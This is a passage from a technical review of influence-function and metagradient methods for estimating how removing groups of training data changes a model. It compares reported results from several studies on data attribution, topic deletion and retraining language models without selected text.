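Heo and colleagues also used the pairwise term to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When data are added, the gradient term changes sign and the curvature term does not, so the formula penalizes examples that resemble those already chosen. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples and fine-tuned the model on them. The average score was 66.9 when they selected examples using the pairwise term, 63.0 when they selected at random and 57.3 when they selected the examples with the highest first-order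 scores. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, first-order selection scored 19.4, compared with 46.8 for random selection. These results suggest that redundancy among training examples matters in language models too, although the experiment did not check predicted effects against retraining.

### A separate multiplier for each cluster

The exact multiplier for a first-order shift depends on how much curvature remains in each direction. Choi and colleagues approximate these multipliers by dividing the removed group into a few clusters of examples with similar gradients. Let Δ₁, …, Δₘ be the first-order shifts from removing each of m clusters. Their estimate is

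δ = α₁Δ₁ + … + αₘΔₘ

where the multipliers α minimize

½ δᵀ(G − Gₛ)δ − δᵀ Σ gᵢ

G is the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian of the full data, and Gₛ is the removed group's part of it. If every multiplier is 1, δ is the ordinary estimate. Minimizing over all directions instead of m would give a full Newton step on the remaining data, with damping. The clusters reduce the problem to m equations.

One multiplier may not be enough, as the earlier sign-reversal example shows. One removed example supplied 9 of the 10 units of curvature in its direction, and the other supplied 1 of the 10 in its own. The first-order shift was (0.1, 0.1), but retraining gave (1, 0.11). With a single cluster, the best multiplier is 2, which gives (0.2, 0.2). With each example in its own cluster, the multipliers are 10 and 1.11, and the estimate matches retraining exactly. On a test point with features (1, −2), the single-cluster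 estimate still predicts a fall in the output, while the two-cluster estimate correctly predicts a rise of 0.78.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on 100 random groups for each combination of model and removal fraction. They predicted the change in loss on each of 100 test examples and compared the predictions with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of with retraining. The table gives the median R² across test examples.

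| Model and removal fraction | First-order | One cluster | Two clusters | Full Newton-type step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Dogfish, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Neural network, MNIST, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | – |

The first-order estimates already ranked the groups almost perfectly, with median Spearman correlations of at least 0.98, so the correction mainly improved the predicted sizes of the effects. On Dogfish, using ten clusters raised R² further, to 0.983.

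The ResNet-9 result is surprising because a random 1% of the data should supply only about 1% of the curvature in a typical direction, and the resulting multiplier of about 1.01 could not raise R² from 0.891 to 0.965. The removed examples must supply much more than 1% of the curvature in the direction that their removal moves the model, probably because a few unusual examples dominate the group's gradient. On MNIST, one group of 6,000 images split into clusters of 5,997 and 3. Across all the MNIST groups, leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution lowered the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636.

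Wide variation in influence within a group can also be a sign that an estimate is unreliable. A group's total may be close to zero because its members have weak effects or because strong effects cancel out. Choi and colleagues measure this variation with Bregman information, which for a given target is half the variance of the members' influence scores. At a removal fraction of 1%, its median rank correlation with the squared error of the first-order estimate was 0.87 on Dogfish, 0.70 on MNIST and 0.53 on CIFAR-10. At 50%, these correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.15.

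A low spread can be misleading for a coherent group, because the error can come from the similarity of the removed examples and the spread only detects differences between them. In the topic model, the 99 examples are identical, so the variance of their scores is zero, yet the first-order estimate is 100 times too small.

Clustering can also save time without correcting for interactions. *Clustered Influence Functions* (Badó and Fenech, 2026) clusters the gradients of the training data, multiplies each cluster's average gradient by the inverse curvature once, and stores the resulting parameter shifts. To estimate the effect of removing a group, it counts the group's members in each cluster and adds up the stored shifts, weighted by those counts. This is useful for comparing many groups, as in cross-validation and data debugging, two of the uses the paper describes.

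For 150 groups from CIFAR-10, the method reduced the computing time for ResNet-18 from 75 hours to 5.4 hours. The rank correlation was 0.75, apparently with the ordinary estimates, and was 0.94 with 50 clusters. But the method still approximates the additive estimate. In the topic model, the 99 identical examples would form a perfect cluster, and the method would return exactly the first-order answer of −0.0099.

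### Why the reported gains are not comparable

A gain of 0.67 for the target-side term looks far larger than a gain of 0.08 for two clusters, but the two numbers measure different things. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Basu and colleagues | Heo and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed groups | Random or from one class | Examples with similar model outputs | Random |
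| Reference | Retraining | Retraining from scratch | PBRF |
| Target function | Mainly the loss on one misclassified example | Average held-out loss | Loss on each of 100 test examples |
| Measure | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | R² and Spearman correlation |

The first-order estimate scored 0.98 or better at ranking groups in one set of experiments and near zero in the hardest cases of another. Part of the difference must come from the tests, because random groups are easier to rank than similar ones, and the first-order estimate is the derivative of the PBRF, so it matches the PBRF more easily than it matches retraining. Choi and colleagues discuss the other two corrections but do not run them on their groups. Neither set of results shows how well the cluster method would rank similar groups when compared with retraining, or how accurately the target-side term would predict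 the size of an effect.

In the topic model, the measured accuracy of the correction depends heavily on whether the reference is the PBRF or retraining. With the damping from the previous section, the multiplier for a single cluster moves the estimated change in the weight from −0.009 to −0.091. This matches the PBRF exactly and would receive a perfect score against it, but retraining changes the weight by −0.99.

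Without damping, the single-cluster estimate would equal the Newton step and give the right weight. But Choi and colleagues keep the linear approximation of the target, so the 50-fold error in the predicted rise in loss would remain. The table pairs each undamped estimate of the weight with each treatment of the target.

| Estimate of the weight | Change in θ | Rise in loss, linear target | Rise in loss, quadratic target |
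|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | −0.0099 | 0.000099 | 0.000148 |
| Two terms of the series | −0.0197 | 0.000197 | 0.000391 |
| Newton step or one cluster | −0.9900 | 0.0099 | 0.49995 |

Only the bottom right entry equals the actual rise. Correcting just one of the two linear approximations leaves a large error, and adding a single term to each also falls far short. An accurate prediction requires both the full remaining curvature and the target's curvature. This is easier in the topic model than it usually is, because the model's losses are exactly quadratic and its examples all act on one weight.

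### Examples that mask one another

Interactions cause a different problem when researchers are searching for the most influential group. If two examples make up for each other's absence, they mask each other and neither receives a high score. Hu and colleagues study this search in linear regression. Checking every possible group quickly becomes impossible, and a closely related problem is NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient exact algorithm.

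They write the effect of removing two examples in terms of their separate effects. Let Aᵢ be the leave-one-out effect of example i on a test prediction, hᵢ its leverage, rᵢ the model's error on it, and hᵢⱼ the cross-leverage of examples i and j. Also let vᵢ be the test prediction's sensitivity to example i, so that vᵢrᵢ is the first-order estimate. The joint effect is

[(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(Aᵢ + Aⱼ) + hᵢⱼ(vᵢrⱼ + vⱼrᵢ)] / [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²]

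If the cross-leverage is zero, this is just Aᵢ + Aⱼ. Otherwise the joint effect can be much larger or smaller than the sum.

Suppose two identical examples each have a leverage of 0.45 and a first-order estimate of 1. Removing one changes the prediction by 1.8, but removing both changes it by 20. Now suppose that two other examples, with negligible leverage and no overlap, each have an effect of 4. The various methods estimate the two pairs as follows:

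| Method | Identical pair | Unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 2 | 8 |
| Sum of leave-one-out effects | 3.6 | 8 |
| Two terms of the series | 3.8 | 8 |
| Actual effect | 20 | 8 |

All three estimates rank the unrelated pair first, although removing the identical pair has two and a half times the effect. The target-side correction cannot help either, because the interaction here comes entirely from the training loss. A prediction in linear regression is linear in the parameters, so H_f is zero and the pairwise term vanishes.

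The joint effect can also be smaller than one of the separate effects, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation. Suppose two examples have leverages of 0.5, a cross-leverage of 0.4, errors of 1 and −1, and sensitivities of 0.1 and −1. Removing them separately raises the test prediction by 0.2 and 2, so a search based on individual effects would add both to the group. Removing both raises it by only 1.22. The examples have similar features but pull the fitted line in opposite directions, and removing one changes the effect of removing the other.

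Hu and colleagues prove that ranking examples by their exact leave-one-out effects finds the most influential group if all cross-leverages are zero, but can fail if any is nonzero. Recalculating the scores after each removal works better, including in their experiments with classification and neural networks.

Earlier examples of such failures mostly involved adversarially constructed data or the removal of more than 1% of a dataset. Huang and colleagues looked for failures with smaller removals from data that were not adversarially constructed, and the gene-activity data described earlier are one example. They also point to a failure with a different cause, in a hierarchical model whose target was a variance, because a straight-line estimate does not account for the fact that a variance cannot be negative.

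Masking could cause a developer to miss relevant texts when using influence scores to choose the forget set for a topic. If two sources cover the same material, each text may have a low score because the other source would make up for its removal. Selecting only the highest-scoring texts could then leave one of the sources in the training data, and the model would keep most of what it had learned about the topic.

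## Exact derivatives through the whole training run

An influence estimate for a neural network can have two sources of error. The derivative may be wrong because it is computed from the final model with an approximate Hessian, and extrapolating linearly from it may mispredict the effect of removing the data completely. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separated the two by computing the derivative exactly, through every step of training, and then extrapolating linearly as other methods do. Any remaining error must come from the extrapolation.

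### Working backward through training

Training is a sequence of updates. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), step t changes the parameters to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

The sum runs over the examples in that step's batch, ηₜ is the learning rate, and wᵢ is the weight of example i, normally 1. The metagradient is the derivative of the target function f with respect to these weights. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compute it with REPLAY, an algorithm that works backward from the trained model (*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, 2025).

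Let a be the sensitivity of the target to the parameters. At the end of training it is simply the gradient of f. For each earlier step, the algorithm then makes two calculations:

contribution of example i = −ηₜ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)ᵀaₜ₊₁

aₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) aₜ₊₁

The first is the effect of giving example i slightly more weight at this step. The second carries the sensitivity back by one step, using the Hessian Hₜ of the batch's loss. An example's entry in the metagradient is the sum of its contributions over all steps. The estimated effect of removing a group is the negative of the sum of its members' entries, so the estimate is still additive.

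If SGD converges on a convex loss, the metagradient gives the ordinary influence formula. If training stops early or uses another optimizer, the metagradient accounts for that, unlike the influence formula.

The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, in reverse order, but a large model's parameters take up too much space to save at every step. REPLAY saves a few of these states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. For a run of T steps, it stores on the order of log T states and computes on the order of T log T steps. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source version that stores about √T states and avoids the extra factor of log T in computation.

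### Why training must respond smoothly

Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients of standard training procedures are often infinite or of little use. One possible reason is that each step of the backward recursion multiplies the sensitivity in a direction with curvature σ by 1 − ησ. This factor is greater than 1 if the curvature is negative, and the growth compounds over thousands of steps. A tiny change in the data weights can then lead to a very different model, and no linear approximation will predict the effect of a full removal.

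Engstrom and colleagues measured smoothness by training once on the original data, once on slightly perturbed data, and once on data perturbed twice as much. If training responds smoothly, the second increment moves most parameters in the same direction as the first. For the image classifier ResNet-9, they improved smoothness by widening the network, moving its normalization layers ahead of the nonlinear ones, and scaling down its outputs. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly.

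Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root is unbounded near zero, so Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the root. They also suggest differentiating only through the steps after the first few hundred, although this ignores the influence of the data in those first steps. Their results therefore apply to training procedures they had adjusted to respond smoothly.

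### A question about one specific model

In the usual test, researchers retrain several times on each subset and average the outputs. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the initialization and the data order, so that training twice on the same data gives the same model. They remove an example by setting its weight to zero. Training noise no longer lowers the score, so a perfect method would score 1 with a single retraining per subset.

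But the new test checks predictions of how this particular model would have turned out without certain data, while the usual test checks predictions of how models trained without that data would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-model predictions over many seeds would give an accurate prediction of the average behavior.

The two answers can differ greatly for individual examples. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) computed metagradient scores for the same blocks of text in training runs that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rank correlation between the scores from any two runs was at most 0.09. A developer therefore cannot rely on the scores from one run to predict what models in general would lack if trained without a certain text.

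### Accuracy on random removals

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method in three settings:

| Model | Training data | Target functions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Loss on each of 50 test images |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,608 passages from WikiText | Loss on each of 50 test passages |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned through a small set of added weights | About 270,000 instruction examples | Loss on each of 32 exam questions |

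MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B when a random 1% of the data was removed. Existing methods scored 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. The two baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC, scored below 0.4 in all three settings. Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with 400 retrained models and obtained an LDS of 0.983 for MAGIC and 0.257 for EK-FAC.

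MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects. For a randomly chosen test example in each setting, its predicted losses nearly matched the actual losses, while the baselines' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

All these methods add up individual scores, so additivity cannot explain why the baselines did so badly at 1%. Most of their error must come from the derivative. Some may come from the test, however, because the baselines do not use the data order of the particular run and so cannot predict effects that depend on it.

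A derivative can also be wrong because it assumes the wrong optimizer. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*) examined methods that differentiate through training as if the optimizer were SGD, even when it was AdamW, a variant of Adam. For GPT-2, differentiating through AdamW instead raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate tested, and from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest. These figures are for dropping one example from one training step.

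MAGIC's own score falls as the removal fraction rises to 20%, a decline that Ilyas and Engstrom show in a graph and attribute to curvature. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, give exact values for two removal fractions, each based on 300 random subsets and 500 test queries:

| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
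| Small language model, fine-tuned on TinyStories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The derivative is the same however many examples are removed, so the fall in LDS from 0.909 to 0.778 comes from extrapolation. Because the LDS is unaffected by any scaling error that all subsets share, the extrapolation error must differ between random subsets of equal size.

### An exact derivative for the topic model

The topic model shows how the extrapolation error depends on the length of training. Suppose we train its weight from 0 by gradient descent on all the data, with a learning rate of 0.001. Without the 99 topic examples, the weight would stay at 0. The table compares the actual effect of removing these examples with the estimate from the exact metagradient.

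| Training steps | Actual change in θ | Metagradient estimate | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.099 | −0.099 | 100% |
| 5 | −0.405 | −0.326 | 80% |
| 10 | −0.645 | −0.386 | 60% |
| 20 | −0.870 | −0.273 | 31% |
| 50 | −0.985 | −0.038 | 4% |
| 100 | −0.990 | −0.010 | 1% |

After one step, the weight is proportional to the number of topic examples, so a linear prediction is exact. With longer training, the weight approaches 1 even if many of the examples are missing, so each one seems to matter little. By step 100, the exact derivative gives almost the same answer as the ordinary influence formula, and that answer is about 100 times too small.

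This may explain why the score for the TinyStories model did not fall. It was fine-tuned for only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, while the ResNet-9 trained from scratch for 2,000 steps. Deng and colleagues likewise found that estimates improved with lower learning rates and fewer remaining steps. For a small network on MNIST, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 raised the rank correlation from 0.21 to 0.79.

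Even at 20%, a random removal takes only about a fifth of a topic's examples, so these scores are weak evidence of accuracy when a whole topic is deleted. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, also warns that random removals may not represent the removal of many closely related examples. Gunn instead uses higher-order derivatives through training, compressed by taking them in random directions. If these derivatives shrink fast enough as their order rises, the predictions can be made as accurate as desired for a small, fixed number of deletions. A stronger version of this assumption extends the guarantee to larger numbers. Gunn tested the assumption only in minimal experiments with a tiny language model. Removing a whole topic may require many higher-order terms, as it did in the topic model.

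### Differentiating through pretraining

Ilyas and Engstrom's language-model results are for fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tried to differentiate through the whole training of an 86-million-parameter language model, which took 30,518 steps. The sensitivity grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over the run, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the sensitivity during the backward pass prevented the overflow, but the resulting scores had an LDS of only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs.

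Differentiating through shorter stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues trained four checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model for another 100 steps and differentiated through only those steps. The median LDS for removing a random 1% of the new data was between 0.86 and 0.99. In one series of tests on the smaller model, the score fell from at least 0.57 with 100 steps to 0.28 with 200 and −0.08 with 400.

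A short stretch late in training cannot show what a model would be like if it had never seen a topic, because the stretch starts from parameters that may already reflect the topic. The proximal Bregman response function also starts from such parameters.

### The cost of each target

Each target requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training, according to Ilyas and Engstrom. The average loss on a set of questions counts as one target, so a single pass can cover a model's overall performance on a topic. But if the group to remove is already known, retraining without it takes only one training run and gives the exact answer. Metagradients save computation when there are many groups to compare and few targets.

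Chen and colleagues reduce the cost for many separate targets. A single backward pass can differentiate any weighted combination of targets, so they run a limited number of well-chosen combinations and estimate each target's scores from the results. Each backward pass also requires a forward one. For 500 test queries and 100 backward passes, their SPELL method had these scores:

| Model and removal fraction | SPELL, 100 passes | Exact, 500 passes |
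|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, 1% | 0.454 | 0.909 |
| ResNet-9, 5% | 0.371 | 0.778 |
| TinyStories model, 1% | 0.545 | 0.995 |
| TinyStories model, 5% | 0.549 | 0.996 |

A fifth of the backward passes thus gives about half the score. A second method, MAGE, reproduces the full table of influence scores with less total error but scores lower on the LDS, because a few targets dominate the total. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the test images accounted for 99% of the squared influence. Both methods approximate the exact metagradient, so neither corrects the extrapolation.

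A cheaper approach, SOURCE, approximates the backward pass itself. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, divide training into a few segments and treat the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps with learning rate η then scales the gradient by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

This is close to the influence formula's 1/σ for strongly curved directions. It approaches ηK for flat ones, because the parameters have not had time to move far along them during training. SOURCE needs only a handful of saved checkpoints, and it takes as much compute as running EK-FAC once per checkpoint.

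On random halves of the data, SOURCE outperformed the other methods on nearly every task. Its advantage was largest for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. But in Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 test of a single model, it scored 0.387, much closer to EK-FAC's score than to MAGIC's.

### Removing chosen tokens and whole families of data

Two experiments used metagradients and then removed non-random groups. Quirke and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter language model whose original training data had been filtered to exclude material related to hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of such material. They scored every token by its influence on a biosecurity test and retrained without the most influential 10%. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

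The scores therefore identified tokens that mattered as a group, even when 10% of the data was removed. But Quirke and colleagues did not compare the predicted rise in loss with the actual one, and they removed the highest-scoring tokens rather than all the text on a topic.

Lee and colleagues came closer to deleting a topic. Their training data was half web text and half arithmetic in four formats, which they call families. They tested the model on 200 problems that required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never appeared in the arithmetic data. They continued training from a checkpoint that solved 17 of these problems, each time leaving out either one family or an equal number of random blocks.

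The table shows the average number of problems solved over three runs. The last column is each family's share of the 5% most helpful blocks divided by its share of the data.

| Removed data | Problems solved | Overrepresentation among helpful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 | – |
| Worked examples | 0 | 2.64 |
| Single-operation facts | 126 | 2.14 |
| Code traces | 139 | 1.39 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 | 1.21 |

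The more overrepresented a family was among the helpful blocks, the more its removal hurt test performance. With only four families, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. Worked examples also had an unfair advantage, because they were the only family in the same format as the test.

The influence estimate for the whole family is the sum of its blocks' scores, not its degree of overrepresentation. Worked examples were also overrepresented among the most harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero. Someone adding up the scores would therefore have had little warning that removing the whole family would prevent the model from learning the task. The comparison is indirect, because the scores cover two passes through the data and predict a loss, while the deletion runs made eight passes and were evaluated on accuracy. Still, the topic model showed the same pattern.

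## Language models retrained without selected text

Lee and colleagues deleted families of fixed-format arithmetic data, which is unlike the text that language models usually learn from. Three studies from the fall of 2026 removed ordinary text instead.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences with the highest estimated influence on how well a model learned a grammatical rule. Sindlinger and colleagues used filters to find sentences containing a given rule or fact, retrained without them, and checked whether influence estimates identified those sentences. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) tested their estimates on random halves of a fine-tuning set and also removed its top-ranked passages.

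| | Dai and colleagues | Sindlinger and colleagues | Heo, Rosser and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 67 million parameters, trained from scratch | GPT-2 small and medium designs, trained from scratch | GPT-2, fine-tuned |
| Training data | 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences | 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens | WikiText-2 |
| Removed text | 60,000 top-ranked sentences (2.5%) | All sentences that the filters caught | A random half, or 50 to 300 top-ranked passages |
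| Control | Random, lexically similar and direct-evidence groups | The model trained on all the data | Random passages |

Experiments like these can support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that high-scoring text matters more than random text, that predicted effects correlate with actual effects across many groups, and that the predicted effects are the right size.

### Sentences that support a grammatical rule

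Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Patil and colleagues had already shown that models can learn these rules without the sentences that directly illustrate them, so other text must provide indirect evidence. Dai and colleagues used influence estimates to find this evidence.

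For each phenomenon, the researchers estimated every training sentence's influence on the model's preference for the grammatical sentences in a few hundred pairs. They set aside the sentences that a hand-written filter recognized as direct evidence and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest. They then retrained the model from the same initialization, with the same data order, and measured its accuracy on pairs not used for scoring. Five initializations per phenomenon gave 75 comparisons.

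They compared the results with three other removals of 60,000 sentences:

- random sentences, matched to the influential ones by length and word frequency
- the sentences that share the most vocabulary with the test pairs, according to the search-engine formula BM25
- a random sample of the direct evidence, for the five phenomena that had enough of it

In all 75 comparisons, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones. Averaged over the five initializations, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. The table gives the accuracy after each removal for seven of the phenomena.

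| Phenomenon | No removal | Random | Similar words | Direct evidence | Influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, regular and irregular plurals | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| Verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Passive | 86.9% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
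| "At least" and "at most" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 40.1% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | – | 6.3% |
| "Ever" and similar words in questions | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | – | 3.7% |

Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's sentences lowered it by a median of 0.3. The influential sentences therefore helped mainly with their own phenomenon rather than with accuracy in general.

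Shared vocabulary does not explain the result either. Removing the lexically similar sentences made little difference for most phenomena, although it lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for questions with words like "ever".

The comparison with direct evidence is harder to interpret. The influential sentences were the highest-ranked of more than a million, while the direct evidence was a random sample, so the two groups differ in more than the kind of evidence they contain. For most of the five phenomena, much of the direct evidence also stayed in the training set. The most complete deletion was for verb agreement across a relative clause, where the sample made up 87% of the direct evidence. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, perhaps because the model could still learn the rule from the remaining 13% or from other sentences.

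Some of the evidence counted as indirect is also quite direct. The filter for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns matches only nouns that appear in BLiMP, so a sentence containing "those products" stays in the training data.

### How much a win over random text proves

Outperforming a random group is an easy test when the groups are this large. Suppose that the effects of individual sentences add up, and that scores and effects are normally distributed with a correlation of only 0.1. The top 2.5% of sentences then have a mean score 2.34 standard deviations above the overall average, so their mean actual effect is 0.234 standard deviations above average. Over 60,000 sentences, this adds up to about 14,000 standard deviations. The total for a random group typically varies by only about 245 standard deviations, the square root of 60,000.

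Scores that are nearly useless for individual sentences could therefore win all 75 comparisons, as long as the effects could be distinguished from training noise. The size of the accuracy drops is more informative than the number of wins, because it shows that the text selected using the estimates had a substantial combined effect.

Several of the accuracies in the table are far below the 50% expected from random guessing. After the removal, the models consistently preferred sentences such as "It's herself who criticized Karen" to the grammatical version. A likely reason is that the selection removes sentences that push the model toward the right answer and keeps those that push it toward the wrong one. A model trained without any relevant text might behave quite differently from one trained without only the most influential text.

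The original models had barely learned some of these constructions. Across the 15 phenomena, the rank correlation between the original accuracy and the extra drop was −0.78, so the extra drop was generally largest where the original models were least accurate. Dai and colleagues caution that for such phenomena, removing the text may only have shifted preferences among BLiMP's sentence templates.

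For two phenomena, they also tested removing a smaller group. The table shows the rise in loss on held-out pairs, relative to removing a random group of the same size.

| Phenomenon | Top 20,000 removed | Top 60,000 removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between determiner and noun | 0.130 | 0.217 | 1.7 |
| Verb agreement, regular and irregular plurals | 0.041 | 0.102 | 2.5 |

An additive estimate would also predict a ratio below three, because the extra 40,000 sentences have lower scores than the first 20,000. Strong redundancy could have made the ratio much higher. In the topic model, for example, removing 90 of the 99 examples has 21 times the effect of removing 30. The effects on these two phenomena show no sign of accelerating in this way, but the removals probably left much of the relevant text in place.

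These results also do not show that the estimates had the right size, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge. They divided each sentence's score by a measure of its gradient's length to keep sentences with very large gradients from dominating the ranking. As a result, the scores of the sentences in a group do not add up to the group's first-order influence estimate.

### Relevant text and the effect of removing it

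Sindlinger and colleagues selected text for removal by its grammar or content instead of its influence score. They chose four grammatical constructions and a large set of facts, each linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. For each construction, they removed the sentences that a grammatical parser identified as containing it. For each fact, they removed sentences that mentioned both entities, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was not too common.

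For each test pair that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, they then ranked a sample of about five million sentences by influence and looked at the top ten. A sentence's score was its influence on the correct version of the pair minus its influence on the incorrect one, computed with several approximations of the Hessian.

The table gives the accuracy of the largest models when trained with and without the filtered text. The last column gives the best result from any method, measured as the share of its top ten sentences that have the property.

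| Property | All data | Filtered data | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Words like "any" that need a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

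Random guessing would score 50% on the grammatical pairs and close to zero on the facts, because the facts test required a model to rank the right answer first under three different phrasings.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Dai and colleagues found a similar mixture. Direct evidence made up at most 34% of any phenomenon's 60,000 most influential sentences, although it dominated the very top of some rankings.

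Influence estimates can find relevant text without accurately predicting the effect of removing it. Of the four constructions, the estimates were best at finding sentences like "There are few cars", but removing those sentences lowered accuracy by 6.8 points. They were worst at finding reflexives, whose removal lowered accuracy by 25.1 points. A simple search for shared words was better at finding reflexives, which appeared in all of its top ten sentences.

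Group averages gave similar results. In most cases, sentences with the property had a higher average score than the rest of the data. The exceptions included reflexives scored with K-FAC, which is a simpler relative of EK-FAC and was the most consistent method overall. Removing the reflexives reduced accuracy to chance, so a developer relying on their average K-FAC score could have missed their importance.

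The results for facts are also noisier than they look. The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 facts that the full model knew, but its accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, or about 103 of the 3,221 facts, so it must have gained about 158 facts that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing some entities made it easier to pick the right answer to other questions. Training noise may also have contributed, since they used only one random seed and did not keep the data order fixed. If noise also caused many of the losses, even accurate influence estimates would not have ranked the removed sentences highly for those facts.

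### Random halves and top-ranked passages

Heo, Rosser and Kim wanted to make influence estimates easy to reuse. For GPT-2, the gradient of one training example takes up 162 megabytes, so storing gradients for a whole dataset is impractical. Their method keeps the most informative directions of each gradient and stores only the sign of each coordinate and a shared scale for each part of the network.

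To test whether the compressed estimates still predict retraining, they calculated a linear datamodeling score (LDS) from 100 fine-tuning subsets, each a random half of WikiText-2. Their method scored higher with 96 kilobytes per example than every rival compression method did with 1,536. With 384 kilobytes, it scored close to uncompressed K-FAC.

This is evidence that predictions correlate with outcomes for random halves of the data, but it does not show whether they do for whole topics. The experiments on grammar did not test for this correlation.

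In their other experiment, they scored each 512-token passage by its total influence on 50 validation passages, removed the 50 to 300 highest-scoring passages, and fine-tuned GPT-2 again with five random seeds. The largest removal was roughly 6% of the fine-tuning data. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose more on the 50 validation passages than when they used rival compression methods to select what to remove.

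All of these runs started from the original GPT-2 weights. Passages were removed only from the fine-tuning data, so any similar text in GPT-2's original training data had already shaped the model. The result therefore applies to what fine-tuning adds, not to everything the model has learned about a subject.

Retraining models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Heo, Rosser and Kim measured how closely their rankings matched those of uncompressed EK-FAC. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more with EK-FAC generally had a higher LDS, with a rank correlation of 0.95 or 0.84 depending on the measure of agreement. This supports using agreement with EK-FAC to judge compressed versions of it, but agreement would be a poor way to judge a fundamentally better method. MAGIC predicted retraining far more accurately than EK-FAC did, so an estimate could match EK-FAC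 perfectly and still predict retraining badly.

### Predicted sizes remain untested in these studies

None of the three studies compares the predicted size of an effect with the actual size. MAGIC did well in such a comparison, but only for random removals.

Heo, Rosser and Kim could have compared the predicted and actual effects of removal without any further training. Apart from a constant factor, the summed scores of the removed passages predict how much the total validation loss will rise, and the measured perplexities give the actual rise. Dai and colleagues could make the same comparison using scores not divided by gradient length.

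Repeating such a test with many different groups takes a lot of compute. Training 275 models took Dai and colleagues about 5,700 GPU-hours, whereas estimating the influence scores took 190 hours on less powerful GPUs. Researchers understandably often test an estimate against other estimates instead, but this can hide the errors that matter for large groups.

### A test of additivity without retraining

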